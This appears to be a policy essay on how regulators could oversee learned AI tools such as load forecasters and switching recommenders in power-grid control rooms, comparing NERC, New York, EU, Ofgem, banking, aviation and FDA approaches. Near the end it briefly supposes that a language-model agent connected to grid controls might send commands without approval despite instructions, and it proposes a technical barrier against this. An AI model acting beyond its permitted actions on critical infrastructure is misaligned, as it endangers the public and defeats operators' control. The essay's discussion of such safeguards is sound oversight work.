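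NERC's paper takes no position on whether control rooms should use AI. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC considered that question unhelpful because its survey and interviews had shown that companies were already using AI there. The paper instead suggests questions to ask about what a tool can do and what a company has to change before using it.

The paper covers "narrow" AI, including language models, which developers train for a specific task and which doesn't work outside it. NERC's example is a solar forecasting model, which nobody should rely on to predict wind. That mistake is easy to spot, but a load model trained on mild winters is just as far outside its training on a 0°F morning, and operators could miss this because the model's name and display stay the same.

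NERC's position is that the operator should have the final say. It points out that new technologies have often failed at first because their designers paid too little attention to how people would work with them. Its main recommendations follow from that:

- Operators should be able to question a tool's answers during a shift, and should help find better ways to develop and test it.
- Companies shouldn't treat people as hazards to design out of the process.
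- If a tool frees some of an operator's attention, the company shouldn't use it up with extra tasks and distractions.

The last recommendation is the easiest to break by accident. If an alarm filter saves an operator 15 minutes an hour and the company then gives that operator a second desk's phone calls, the operator has no more time than before to check whether the filter has hidden something.

### Work since the white paper

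No reliability standard on learned control-room tools appears to be in development, although NERC's draft plan for 2027–2029 names AI tools as a subject of standards work. AI also appears in draft definitions that PJM (2026) showed its members in September, for a project on the power data centres use. The definitions list "artificial intelligence training, deployment, and delivery" among the activities that can make a building a "Computational Load Site". Unlike any rules on learned tools, the first of the data-centre rules have a deadline. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026) reports that NERC promised in March to file them by the end of the year, and that FERC agreed they were urgent.

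FERC's other recent reliability rules deal largely with cybersecurity and extreme weather. One example from MRO (2026) is TPL-008-1, a standard FERC approved in February 2025 on planning the transmission system for extreme temperatures. A company could reuse planning cases built for this standard to test a load model in severe cold, although the standard covers the transmission system, not the model.

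In July 2026, FERC staff held a two-day conference on load forecasting, grid-enhancing technologies and better software, and the agency then invited comments, according to FERC's *Docket No. AD10-12-017* (2026). FERC presented the software part as a way to make markets and planning more efficient, although the conference was an obvious place to discuss how learned forecasts behave in storms. The conference also created no duties.

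#### Security

NERC has done more on security. In January 2026 it released a review of its cybersecurity standards and of new threats to the grid. Georgoulis, in *CIP Roadmap*, says the review includes a full register of risks. Texas RE's *CIP Roadmap* (2026) presents a survey that ranked 21 of these risks, with attacks on AI tools 18th and "Regulatory Lag" 20th. The ranking measures how much respondents worried about attackers, not how much they worried about model errors that no attacker caused. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC's recommendations include possible changes to standards, security guidance and continued monitoring of risks.

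NERC is also exploring a separate set of security standards for cloud services and systems run by outside companies. The law firm Morgan Lewis calls this set the "100-series" in *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) and expects it to affect audits and vendor contracts. The new standards could make it easier for utilities to use vendor-hosted models.

Canadian provinces set their own dates for enforcing the shared standards. *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, IESO, lists 1 July 2028 for CIP-010-5, the revised standard on software changes. Ontario will therefore have the same gap on retraining.

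#### Advice from a regional entity

Texas RE rates AI as a moderate risk to reliability. In the talk *Artificial Intelligence*, its analyst Dziho (2026) recommends good data management, explainable models, human review of recommendations, secure access and fitting AI into "existing NERC/CIP frameworks". The talk was educational, not a ruling on compliance. Relying on the existing standards would also leave their gaps in place. For example, they don't require anyone to define the range over which a tool has been validated.

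Dziho built two small models to show how the technology works, and their results illustrate what a regulator would need to ask. One sorted the buses of a 180-bus network into normal and at risk of voltage problems. On 45 test buses, it did as follows:

| | Model said "at risk" | Model said "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| Really at risk | 16 | 5 |
| Really normal | 2 | 22 |

The model was right 84% of the time, but it missed 5 of the 21 at-risk buses (24%). Dziho notes that the data came from a single snapshot of the network and included no contingencies.

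The other model predicted ERCOT's hourly load with an average error of 480 MW, on a system with peaks of 70,000 to 85,000 MW. It had no data on weather or holidays, which Dziho lists as limitations. Both mattered on Christmas Eve 2022, so the low average error is weak evidence of how the model would perform in another storm like Elliott.

### New York's inventory

The New York Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into AI at gas, water and electric utilities on 17 September 2026 (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) calls the inquiry one of the first measures of its kind in the country.

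Utilities must file "a complete inventory" of their AI uses, along with their AI policies and procedures. They must explain how they use each kind of tool and state whether the model is classical machine learning or generative. They report twice a year, and the first reports were due within 60 days, by about 16 November 2026. The Commission will then compare the policies with "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks", according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* (2026).

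The Commission's concerns include hallucinations, bias, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", which roughly describes what happens when a model meets conditions outside its training data. It also admitted that the extent of AI use at New York's utilities "remains unclear". Most of the examples it knew of were outside the control room, such as outage prediction, drone image analysis and a system that finds room on the grid for large customers. National Grid, one of the utilities, said it would provide the inventory.

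The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions". This definition covers both old regression forecasts and a switching tool like TenneT's. Read literally, it also covers conventional contingency analysis. Some utilities may list such software and others may leave it out, so a longer inventory won't necessarily mean a company relies more on learned models.

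An inventory would help companies that don't know which of their tools are learned models, a problem NERC's survey found. To complete it properly, a utility has to ask its vendors what is inside their products. Reporting twice a year is too infrequent for some tools, though, because a model that engineers retrain weekly will go through about 26 versions between reports.

The order probably doesn't bind the New York Independent System Operator, which runs the state's high-voltage grid under FERC regulation. The inventory could therefore include a utility's load forecast but omit the one the system operator uses to schedule most of the state's power plants.

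### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers companies that NERC's standards can't. It applies to providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and to deployers, which use it in their work. A North American vendor that sells a tool to a European grid operator is a provider. A grid operator that builds its own tool is normally both a provider and a deployer.

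The strictest duties for such tools apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count, including AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. For those systems, a provider must:

1. Run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use.
2. Train it on data that represent the conditions of its intended use well enough.
3. Tell users how accurate it was in testing, and which known circumstances could make it less accurate.
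4. Build it to record events automatically.
5. Design it so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it.

The third duty comes close to requiring a written validated range, which no NERC standard does. The fifth covers automation bias, which Article 14 describes as "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The provider must design the system so that its overseers can stay aware of this tendency. The grid operator, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The Act sets no minimum number of wrong recommendations that overseers must catch.

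The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, while a North American reliability coordinator has to keep its evidence on quality of analysis for 30 days. The Act is less specific about what to log, so a company might comply and still lack the inputs and model version needed for a full replay.

A provider that changes a system substantially must assess it again, unless the change is retraining that it planned and documented from the start. In the electricity sector, providers carry out this assessment themselves, without an outside inspector. They must also report serious incidents. If a system causes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days of learning of it. It is unclear whether a blackout that ends the same evening counts as irreversible. Breaches of the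 high-risk duties can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Tools already in service by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

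#### What is a safety component?

It is unclear how many grid tools the Act will cover, because two passages in the version adopted in 2024 support different answers. Article 3 defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". Under that definition, a load forecast could qualify, since a large error during a freeze can leave people without heating.

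Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, is narrower. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's safety but aren't necessary for it to function. Its examples are water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in data centres. A load forecast meets neither condition, because it protects nothing directly and a grid can't run for long without one.

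A learned screener is harder to classify. It helps protect lines from overload, which sounds like a safety function. But if a control room comes to depend on it, the company could argue that the grid now can't function without it and that it is therefore no longer a safety component. Companies would then have the fewest duties for the tools they use most, which would be perverse. A supporter of the wider reading would answer that a recital can help interpret an article but can't override it.

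A tool can avoid the high-risk rules in two other ways. A provider can decide that a listed system isn't high-risk if the system does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but the provider must document its reasons. An agent that flags outage requests for a human reviewer might qualify. Some tools may also not count as "AI systems". In non-binding guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission excluded some machine learning that only speeds up established physics-based simulations. A vendor could argue that this exclusion covers a screener that approximates power flow, although a screener also determines which simulations never run.

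### Advice from Ofgem and the cyber agencies

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* in May 2025. The guidance is for licensed energy companies, other market participants and AI developers, and covers uses from customer service to grid operations. It sets out good practice on governance, risk and staff skills to help keep AI safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. Ofgem asks companies to take more care where a failure would do more harm.

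Ofgem's guidance adds no new legal obligations. Ofgem considers companies already responsible for what their AI does under existing licences and laws, much as NERC's standards make a utility responsible for a vendor's results. British control rooms have more official advice about AI than American ones, but no deadline for an inventory and no AI-specific duty to keep logs.

Security agencies have given the most practical advice about equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its Australian counterpart led the work on *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), with partners that include agencies from Canada, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, including SCADA and the EMS. The guidance focuses on machine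 learning, language models and AI agents, but the agencies say companies can also apply it to older statistical and rule-based automation.

The agencies want companies to understand a model's risks, check that they need AI for the task, set up governance and testing, keep people in charge, and have a safe way to continue if the model fails. Their principles cover drift and the loss of operators' skills as well as attacks. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions. ERCOT's long-term idea of a model that recommends load shedding would go against this advice if staff simply followed the model's output. The principles are voluntary, like the white paper.

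### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Whom it addresses | Tools it reaches | Main demands | Force and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC white paper | Companies, regulators and users in North America | Narrow AI in real-time operations, including language models | Ask what the tool can do; give operators the final say; protect their attention | Advice, November 2024 |
| Texas RE talk | Companies in its region | AI in general | Manage data; have people review recommendations; use existing standards | Advice, March 2026 |
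| New York order | Gas, water and electric utilities under the state commission | Any system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for set objectives | File an inventory and AI policies twice a year | Binding; first reports due about 16 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers | Safety components in electricity supply, with disputed limits | Manage risks; state accuracy; keep logs for six months; provide human oversight | Binding; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
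| Ofgem guidance | Energy companies and AI developers in Great Britain | AI across the energy sector | Good governance, risk management and staff skills | Advice, May 2025 |
| Joint cyber guidance | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | AI in operational technology | Justify the use of AI; test it; keep people in charge and a way to run safely without it | Advice, December 2025 |

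## What kind of rule would fit learned tools?

A rule for learned tools has to suit software as different as a load forecaster and a switching recommender. Suppose a utility with a winter peak of 30,000 MW uses both. The forecaster predicts the next day's load for the software that schedules power plants, and engineers retrain the forecaster every month. The recommender looks for switching actions that would relieve a predicted overload, tests each one with a power flow and a contingency analysis, and shows the operator up to three that pass. The operator usually has about ten minutes to choose.

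Regulators could leave the standards alone and hold utilities responsible for results, issue guidance, or require utilities to keep an inventory of their tools. They could also base duties on how consequential and autonomous each tool is, require utilities to declare the range of conditions in which a tool has been validated and have a tested fallback, approve tools before use, or forbid tools from acting without human approval. Several of these options would work together, and regulators of medicine, banking or aviation already have versions of most of them.

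### Holding utilities to results

The case for judging results is that regulators ultimately care whether the power stays on, and a utility knows its own tools better than an auditor does. A results rule also applies equally to a neural network and an old regression, so nobody has to define AI.

It could work fairly well for the forecaster, because its forecasts can be scored every day. A standard could, for example, limit the error on the ten coldest days of each winter. The limit would have to cover forecasts that are too high as well as too low. If the standard penalized only low forecasts, the utility could add 2,000 MW to every cold-day forecast, and customers would pay for unneeded plants.

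Results reveal much less about the recommender. Suppose that one product would cause a serious event once in 20 years on average, and a better one once in 80 years. The chance of five years without an event is:

- worse product: e^(−5/20) = 78%
- better product: e^(−5/80) = 94%

After five years without a major incident, a regulator has learned very little about which product the utility bought, and a blackout may be the first clear evidence.

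Neither a blackout nor a large forecast error is in itself a violation of the current standards, so a regulator that wants to judge results would need a new one.

### Guidance and inventories: the banking model

US banks have relied on statistical models for decades, and their supervisors have published advice on managing them since 2011. The current version is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies. It recommends that banks generally validate a model before first use, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitor it for deterioration. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force a change.

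In a control room, an engineer who did not build the forecaster would try to make it fail using data from past storms, and would have the authority to delay its launch. This is a good practice, and NERC could recommend it within months by updating its 2019 guidance on quality of analysis. Guidance is easy to write and revise, but probably only careful utilities will follow it.

The bank supervisors openly accept that risk. They say ignoring the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management. NERC's nearest equivalent is the general duty in TOP-001 to maintain reliability, which is a much vaguer basis for a case about a badly tested model. Copying the bank guidance would therefore not give NERC the same power to act.

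Inventories are common in banking too. Supervisors want them so that banks know which models they have and can see the risk of all of them together, including models that share data or assumptions. The invented utility might find that its load, wind and solar forecasts all take temperatures from one weather vendor. A reliability coordinator that collected inventories from eight utilities might find that five of them had bought the same recommender. Engineers wouldn't find either problem by testing one tool at a time.

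An inventory takes a large utility perhaps a few weeks of work, mostly spent following up with vendors. It doesn't by itself make a tool safer, and it goes out of date. But most of the other designs depend on it to identify the tools they cover.

### Consequence and autonomy: the aviation model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by how much authority a person hands over to it. A Level 1 tool informs or advises, and the person makes every decision and carries out every action. A Level 2 tool can select and carry out actions itself while a person oversees it and can override it. A Level 3 tool has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely or not at all.

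The recommender is at Level 1. If the vendor added a button that sent the chosen switching sequence straight to the breakers, the recommender would arguably move to Level 2, because the software would carry out the action. An auditor could check for that button, and a rule that set duties by level would cover an update that changed what the tool was allowed to do.

EASA also considers how much harm a failure could cause. In 2024 it said that it would initially not accept learned components at the most critical levels of software, because aviation has little experience with them. The grid equivalent would be to keep learned models out of protective relays and automatic load shedding until they had a long record in less critical work.

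Ranking the two tools by autonomy alone would put them in the wrong order. The forecaster ranks lowest because it never touches equipment, yet an 8% error at peak would leave the utility 2,400 MW short. Operators would have hours to make up some of that shortfall. A wrong switching action may overload only a single line, but it could also start a cascade within seconds. Both tools probably belong in the top tier for consequence.

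EASA (2026) describes a more useful test in a paper it presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September. For tools that aviation companies use in their own work, the test is whether someone relies on the output without independently verifying it. If people fully verify the output, the tool may not need formal qualification. Otherwise, the scrutiny should match the risk.

By this test, the forecasting model needs more scrutiny than the recommendation model. Physics-based software checks each recommended action before the operator sees it, although an incorrectly recorded switch position could still cause errors in both the recommendation and the check. Nobody can verify a load forecast until the next day, after staff have committed the plants.

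Companies usually sort their own tools, which weakens any tiered system. A utility might say that its forecasts count as verified because staff review every one. An auditor should ask what the reviewers compare the forecasts with and how often they change them. If they changed none of last year's 365 forecasts, the review was probably a formality.

Aviation's scheme is also unfinished. In November 2025, EASA published proposed detailed specifications under the EU AI Act, and it planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit them to each part of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). In June 2026, it released draft guidance that extends to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). Grid regulators can borrow the categories now, but they can't yet learn much from airlines' and manufacturers' experience with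 the rules.

### A declared range and a tested fallback

A validated-range rule would make the utility write down the conditions in which it has tested a tool, detect when conditions leave that range, and have something else ready. Here is what the utility might file:

| | Load forecaster | Switching recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Tested range | 5°F to 102°F, drops of up to 30°F in 12 hours, load up to 31,000 MW | Up to two lines out of service, readings less than five minutes old |
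| Evidence | Cold spells since 2010 that developers kept out of the training data | 2,000 replayed overloads, compared with a slower full search |
| Who notices an exit | Scheduling staff, from the weather forecast | Software, from the switch positions; it alerts the operator |
| Fallback | An older model plus 5% extra capacity | Hide the suggestions; the operator plans redispatch in the study tool |
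| Practice | One day each autumn | One simulator session a year |

The best argument for this design is that it targets the days when learned models are most likely to fail. It doesn't require anyone to explain a neural network, and it works just as well for an old regression model.

The main running cost comes from using the fallback. For the forecaster, 5% extra capacity is 1,500 MW. If keeping plants ready costs $10 per megawatt-hour, a day outside the range costs 1,500 × 24 × $10 = $360,000, and ten such days a year cost $3.6 million. If the extra capacity prevents the utility from shedding 1,500 MW for four hours, and each megawatt-hour of lost supply does $10,000 of damage, it saves $60 million. The fallback therefore pays for itself if it prevents one such event about every 17 years. This result depends heavily on the assumed $10 and $10,000 figures. A utility whose forecaster left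 its range on 100 days a year would have good reason to retrain it.

A declared range can fail because it covers only the conditions someone thought to list. The table has no entry for holidays, so a Christmas Eve that falls on a Saturday would count as within range. A utility could also declare too wide a range. In Winter Storm Elliott, many power plants failed at temperatures above their documented minimums. An auditor therefore needs to see the tests as well as the declared limits, and to check that the fallback works when staff switch to it.

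### Retraining without starting again

The monthly retraining complicates any rule that relies on testing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with the same problem in medical software. A manufacturer needs the FDA's authorisation to sell a device, and usually needs it again before making a significant change. In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to get planned changes approved in advance.

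The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The method must include pass marks set beforehand. If a change is in the plan and passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and its summary of the 2025 version lists the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the reissued guidance also includes a flowchart and example scenarios.

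A plan for the forecaster might allow engineers to add the latest month of data and refit the model, but not to change its inputs or design. Each new version would have to keep its error below 2.2% on average over the past year and below 5% on every storm day in a fixed test set. If a new version failed, the old one would stay in use. For the recommender, the plan might allow new data from the same substations. Extending the tool from eight substations to fifty would fall outside the plan and require a full new round of tests.

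The FDA wants test data that the model never saw in training, generally from different sites. Grid engineers will find this hard because each region has had only a few severe storms, and they will reuse the same storms every month. Suppose a bad version has a 10% chance of passing the storm test by luck. If engineers test five bad versions, with independent results, and keep any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%. A reliability coordinator could reduce this risk by keeping a few storms secret and running the final test itself.

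The FDA's guidance is not binding, but under the law behind it, a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan can end up selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize. A plan also spares manufacturers repeated submissions. NERC can't offer utilities that benefit because it doesn't approve control-room software. A grid version of the rule would have to require a plan and penalise any utility that installs a version of a tool that failed the plan's tests.

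### Approving tools before use

Prior approval is attractive because a reviewer can find a fault before it reaches a control room. A regulator may also be able to get information from vendors that a small utility could not, and every buyer would benefit from the same review.

Requiring approval would cause delays and give the regulator much more work. If 170 transmission operators each retrained two tools a month, a regulator that had to approve every version would receive 4,080 submissions a year. Change plans would eliminate most of these submissions, but the regulator would still need reviewers who understood both machine learning and grid operations. It would probably also need new legal authority over software vendors.

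Approval may also create false confidence, because engineers fit a load model to one region's customers, and a version that works in Florida may not work in Minnesota. The recommender is a better candidate for approval because much of its search software could be the same for every buyer, though each utility would still have to test it on its own network. For the forecaster, it would make more sense to approve the test method and let the utility run the test.

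Leyli-abadi and colleagues go further in their framework for critical infrastructure, in which a regulatory agent also checks the final decision against set indicators. An automated check might finish in ten minutes, but a human regulator could not review individual switching decisions during a storm.

I would reserve prior approval for tools that can act on equipment, where a mistake leaves the least time for correction.

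### Forbidding action without human approval

A ban on actions without human approval is simple to write and audit, and it keeps a named person responsible for each decision. It would have little effect today, because no learned tool in production is known to change the grid on its own. Later it could prevent learned tools from helping during a collapse as fast as Spain's in 2025, when nobody can approve an action in time. A sensible ban would therefore exempt conventional relays and automatic generation control, and allow learned controllers that had passed a much stricter review.

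The ban doesn't change how the forecaster is used, because a person already approves the plant schedule that results from it. For the recommender, the ban ensures that someone clicks to approve a recommendation, but not that they have checked it. EASA likewise considers that simply placing a human in the loop is not enough in aviation.

Telling a software agent not to act would be a weak way for a utility to enforce the ban. Language models don't always follow instructions, as Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory told the 2026 industry panel.

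An agent connected to the control system might send commands, which a load forecaster can't do, so the rule should require a technical barrier. For example, the agent could have read-only access to grid data, while a separate program that the agent can't change sends commands only after an operator confirms them.

### Where the designs give different answers

| Design | Load forecaster | Switching recommender | Stricter for |
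|---|---|---|---|
| Results | A score every day | Too few bad events to judge | Forecaster |
| Guidance | Optional storm tests | Optional replay of past overloads | Neither |
| Inventory | May reveal a model nobody knew was learned | Staff probably know about it already | Neither |
| Duties by autonomy | Lowest level | Level 1, or Level 2 if it sends commands | Recommender |
| Duties by unverified reliance | Nobody can verify it in time | Physics software checks each action | Forecaster |
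| Validated range and fallback | Weather and load limits; extra capacity | Network limits; ordinary studies | Similar for both |
| Prior approval | Approve the test method | Approve the product, then test it locally | Recommender |
| Human approval of actions | No change | No change until it can send commands | Recommender, later |

Much of the evidence from past storms concerns forecasts, so it would be a mistake to leave the forecaster almost unregulated. A regulator that worries mainly about machines taking control would make that mistake by concentrating on the recommender. The validated-range rule is the only design that imposes a substantial duty for both tools and focuses it on the conditions in which each is likely to fail. It still needs an inventory to find the tools and a change plan to keep the tests current.

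### The cost of a rule and the cost of waiting

Paperwork could keep small utilities from using helpful tools. Suppose the range rule takes 200 hours of work to set up and 10 hours a month after that, or 320 hours in the first year. The invented utility could easily do that work. A small one that pays $40,000 a year for its forecast might drop it and return to a spreadsheet, which could well be worse.

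Bank supervisors exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic from their definition of a model, which is reasonable for banks. If a grid standard did the same, a utility could escape its duties by replacing a good forecast with a crude spreadsheet calculation. The duty to test forecasts on past storms should therefore apply to whatever method produces them.

#### Small utilities and secretive vendors

The bank guidance is mainly for organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can matter for smaller ones with complex models. A size threshold is riskier on the grid, where the 2011 blackout spread partly through a network that the industry had treated as unimportant. Exempting tools that can do little harm would be better than exempting every small company.

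Small utilities could share the work instead. Stewart and colleagues describe how Dairyland Power Cooperative built its own generative AI platform, VoltWrite, and now offers it to other rural cooperatives. Utilities could similarly share a test set and a data scientist. A reliability coordinator could also run storm tests for its smaller members, which would give them an independent check they couldn't afford alone.

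Vendors may refuse to reveal their code or training data. The bank supervisors accept this and still expect banks to validate the product and monitor its results. A utility can do much of this without seeing inside the model, by running it on data from past storms and comparing the outputs with what happened. But the utility needs to know what dates the training data covers, because a model may do well on a storm only because it was trained on that storm. It also needs notice before the vendor replaces the model. If a vendor won't provide these two things, using its model is an unreasonable risk.

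Stewart and colleagues note, from experience with other grid technology, that vendors can also go out of business. A tested fallback would be useful in that case too.

#### Rules that age, and tools that never arrive

Stewart and colleagues expect standards to fall behind the adoption of AI and call for other approaches. The bank guidance supports their concern. Bank regulators took 15 years to replace the 2011 version, and the new one leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are changing so fast. CAISO already uses language-model agents to review outages, so a grid rule with the same scope would not cover some of the newest tools in use.

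This is a good argument against rules about particular techniques. It is weaker against a rule requiring each tool to have a tested range and a fallback, because an operator needs to know when to stop trusting a tool regardless of how it works. Stating a range for a language model is harder than stating a temperature range, but a utility could test how many planted conflicts an outage agent finds and list the kinds of requests it has never tested.

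The most serious objection is that delay can also cause blackouts. Suppose a new forecasting model would cut the error on severe winter days from 8% to 5%. At a peak of 30,000 MW, the difference is 900 MW that staff would otherwise fail to plan for. Severe cold spells have put the grid at risk in nearly half of recent winters, so a rule that delayed the model by one winter would have a real chance of doing harm.

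That risk is a reason to test the old tool on the same storms as the new one. If the old one does worse, the utility shouldn't keep it merely because it came first. The bank supervisors let a bank use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent and the bank limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. The utility could similarly run both forecasters through the winter and schedule plants for the higher forecast. This would cost more on most days, but it would protect against one model forecasting far too low, unless both made the same mistake.

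### How fast could NERC write a standard?

The data-centre standards of 2026 are the best recent evidence of how quickly NERC can write standards. NERC's Standards Committee authorised the project on 18 March. In July, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file by 31 December, because FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable could give. NERC's *Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) had scheduled board adoption for December, but Patel reports that NERC filed in November. The work took about eight months, including four after the order.

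The scope narrowed over time. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) describes an April draft that would have covered loads of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kV. By October, according to Walton, the thresholds had risen to 50 MW and 100 kV. A standard on learned tools that is developed quickly might also be narrowed before the final vote.

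A standard on learned tools would be easier in one respect, because NERC already regulates the companies that run control rooms, whereas it had to create a new category of registered company for data centres. But FERC could cite several grid disturbances that computing loads had caused or worsened. No comparable list exists for learned tools, so companies are under less pressure to vote for a standard, and FERC is under less pressure to order one.

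If the vote failed, NERC's board could still send the rule to FERC. RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard* describes how the board used its special authority to do this with a cold-weather standard that lacked ballot approval. That authority is probably best kept for urgent problems, since utilities will have to make any rule on learned tools work in practice.

NERC can also issue an alert, which is faster than writing a standard. NERC (2026) prepared a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, to get companies to act while it was writing the data-centre standards. It could use an alert to ask control rooms which learned tools they rely on, what conditions they have tested them in, and what they would use instead. The answers would help the drafters judge which duties are practical.

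FERC let NERC deliver the data-centre rules in phases, with a plan for the second phase due by March 2027. A standard on learned tools could also be phased, starting with the inventory, the validated range and the fallback, which utilities can set up with existing methods. Change plans and limits on agents could follow once a few utilities had tried them. Even if NERC wrote the first phase quickly, FERC would have to approve it and companies would need time to comply.
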